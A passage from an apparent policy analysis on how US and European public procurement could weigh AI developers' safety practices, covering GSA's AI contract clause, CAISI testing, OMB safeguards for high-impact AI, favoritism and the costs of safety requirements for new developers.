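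But the agency that manages a contract also writes the evaluation, so it might rate a well-connected developer generously and an unpopular one harshly. Losing bidders have some protection under ordinary contracts. In June 2026 GAO partly upheld a protest because the Department of Veterans Affairs had judged past performance with a shortcut that didn't match its own solicitation, according to Perrone's *GAO Reminds Agencies that “Less Favorable” Doesn’t Mean “Ignored”*.

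*Should I Share or Should I Not?*, by Albano, Ferrarese and colleagues, points out that sharing a blacklist of poor performers between agencies multiplies the punishment, because a listed firm loses every agency's business at once. That could deter carelessness, but an unfair mark would do as much harm as a fair one. After the president's order in February 2026, Anthropic lost civilian customers that had no complaint about Claude.

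Independent tests avoid some favoritism because they examine the model itself, and every developer can take the same ones. To skew the results, a favored developer's political allies would have to influence the choice of tests, the pass mark or the tester. But model tests don't cover the developer's security, which an outsider can judge only with access to its offices and systems.

An agency that buys from several developers can more easily suspend a model that turns out to be unsafe, because it has another supplier. GovWin IQ's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors* describes the Pentagon's classified agreements with eight companies as a way to avoid being locked in to one vendor. But giving developers equal shares regardless of safety does not reward caution, so an agency could give the larger share of orders to the developer with the better safety score. A longer list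 of winners could also include a political favorite that would have lost a contest for a single place. Requiring every developer on the list to meet a minimum safety standard would reduce that risk.

### What US and European rules require now

In *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, Vought (2025), the White House budget director, told agencies to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that could have significant effects on the public. The safeguards include testing systems before use, assessing their likely effects, monitoring for harm, and training staff. If an agency can't adequately reduce the risks, it must stop using the system.

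This resembles a safety floor, but it applies to how an agency uses AI, not to which developer wins the contract. The agency carries out the safeguards, and a developer gets no points for strong safety practices. The safeguards also deal mainly with harm from a particular use, such as a wrong decision about someone's benefits, so they would seldom reveal how well a developer guards its model against theft. Vought's companion memo, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), covers buying and reminds agencies that they must obtain "effective and trustworthy" AI in a timely and cost-effective way.

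Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to apply the safeguards or stop using the systems. Of the 28 agencies FedScoop asked, some had met the requirements, others had moved systems out of the high-impact category or still had work to do, and a few seemed to have missed the deadline. That August, the government's personnel office advised agencies that AI tools that help evaluate job applicants probably fall outside the category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). The advice may be right for tools that only sort paperwork, but an official who can decide what counts as high-impact can avoid the safeguards without asking for a waiver.

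The memo doesn't cover AI that is part of a national security system. The Pentagon has its own policies for such systems, including one on autonomous weapons, but the classified agreements that have caused the most controversy are largely outside the civilian rules.

#### GSA's new clause

GSA finished its AI contract clause in the fall of 2026, and it took effect on October 19. The clause applies when an agency buys a chatbot or another product built on a large language model that handles government data. Developers must tell the government within seven days about any major change that weakens a model's safety guardrails, as Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The government may test models for safety, among other things, and suspend their use at any time.

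The seven-day rule concerns safety practices directly and gives agencies information they would otherwise have to find themselves. It conflicts with the Pentagon's request for an OpenAI model with "minimal refusal rates", because that is the kind of change developers must report. But the rule sets no minimum standard for safety, so a developer can weaken its guardrails, send a notice and keep the contract unless an official objects. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a Wiley alert, the clause also overrides any conflicting contractor policy, so an agency could insist on the government's terms even where the developer's own are stricter.

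#### CAISI's agreement with GSA

The most promising candidate for an outside tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In March 2026 CAISI agreed to help GSA evaluate models on USAi, GSA's trial platform. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), the two will develop methods for testing performance, security and functionality in agencies' actual work, write guidelines for assessing models before they go into use, and supply tools for checking them afterwards.

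A shared tester could serve much of the government. Bordoloi (2026) reported for CDO Magazine that more than 25 agencies were using USAi by June 2026 and that GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year. If CAISI tested each model once and shared the results, a small agency wouldn't have to hire its own experts or rely on the developer's account.

So far the agreement provides only advice and tools. NIST's announcement sets no minimum score and doesn't require agencies to reject a model that does badly. GSA describes the goal as helping agencies adopt AI "faster, more securely, and with greater confidence". Those aims can conflict when a test finds a problem just before a planned launch. For CAISI's work to become a minimum standard, the budget office or Congress would have to say which results disqualify a model and who, if anyone, can make an exception.

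#### European law

According to Bocconi University, a 2014 directive lets public buyers in the European Union award contracts on many factors besides price and use past performance to limit who may bid. Andreyanov and colleagues say the law is much stricter in practice and essentially bars the use of past performance except after extremely severe misconduct that courts have punished. Acea's staff worried about a related rule that a scoring formula should be based on the bid, not the bidder.

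A European agency could probably give points for an AI model's results in a safety test, because the model is what the developer is offering. It would have a weaker legal basis for giving points for the developer's history of reporting incidents. US agencies have more freedom to consider both but no general duty to consider either.

### Problems with judging safety

Safety is harder to measure than price, and the worst AI failures may be too rare to count. Acea's approach suggests starting with things an inspector can verify, such as outside testing before release, a process for stopping a release after a dangerous result, and on-time incident reporting. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index looked for some of these at xAI and didn't find them. Such a checklist can't prove that a model is safe, but it can identify a developer that puts little effort into safety.

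If a checklist is fixed, developers may do what is on it and little else. Acea could compare its marks with blackouts, which its contractors couldn't fake. The nearest equivalent for AI is the number of incidents, but developers often know about these before anyone else does. Deducting points for each incident would therefore punish developers that report honestly. An agency could instead give points for prompt and complete reports. It could also have testers vary some of their tests so that developers can't prepare for them all.

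A safety criterion gives officials another way to reward friends. Under GSA's clause, the government may check a model for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and any other factors it chooses. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, said "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final version left less room for political misuse than the drafts, but said an official could still try to "force the hand of a vendor".

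Their concern is justified, and the power to suspend a model adds to it. GSA's June draft allowed a suspension only until the developer had fixed the performance problem. The final clause has no such limit, so an official can suspend a model without identifying a fault. The Italian study of firms under investigation for corruption also supports the concern, because it linked discretion to corruption where officials scored bids on discretionary criteria. An agency can reduce the danger by publishing the tests, weights and pass mark before it sees any bids. It should also keep safety separate from the political neutrality rules that Harper (2026) covers in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, so that a developer can't fail a safety check because of how its model answers political questions.

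#### The cost to newcomers

Minimum safety requirements can protect large developers from competition. An outside evaluation that cost $5 million would take 10% of the revenue of a developer with $50 million in annual revenue, but only 0.01% for one with $50 billion. Ross Nodurft of the Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, told Will (2026) that parts of GSA's clause "could hamper technology companies from participating" in the government market. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that big companies, including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia, also objected to provisions of the June draft, such as the potential exclusion of open-source AI. GSA then relaxed its rules on foreign control for fully open models, but not for models whose developers publish only the weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

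Acea faced the same problem with suppliers that had few or no audits. It gave any firm with fewer than seven inspections in the past year the average index of the firms in that auction. This was fair to newcomers, but only three joined after the announcement. Thirty-six earlier bidders never bid again, though their departures may have had little to do with the reform.

The same solution would be risky for a floor, because a dangerous model from an unknown developer would pass because of its rivals' results. It would be better for the government to pay for testing the newcomer's model. A few million dollars for testing is a reasonable price for an additional bidder on a contract worth tens of millions, but not on one for a small office chatbot, where a short standard test would be enough.

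#### Pressure on testers

Both developers and the government can put pressure on testers. A testing firm paid by a developer may worry about losing the next job if it reports bad results. CAISI doesn't have that problem, but it is part of the administration, and the White House wanted Grok back on GSA's list "ASAP". CAISI's leaders could lose their jobs for failing a favored developer, and they might please their superiors by giving a harsh mark to one that is out of favor.

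Acea chose auditors at random, which made it harder for a contractor to befriend the engineer who would audit its work. An agency could copy this by drawing each evaluation team from several approved laboratories and paying them from a common fund. Random selection protects less well against a president or a cabinet secretary, who can pressure the whole pool. Publishing each developer's results before officials compare the bids would help more, because anyone who wanted to change a result would have to do so in public. For classified tests, the laboratory could send the results to the congressional committees and the buyer at the same time.
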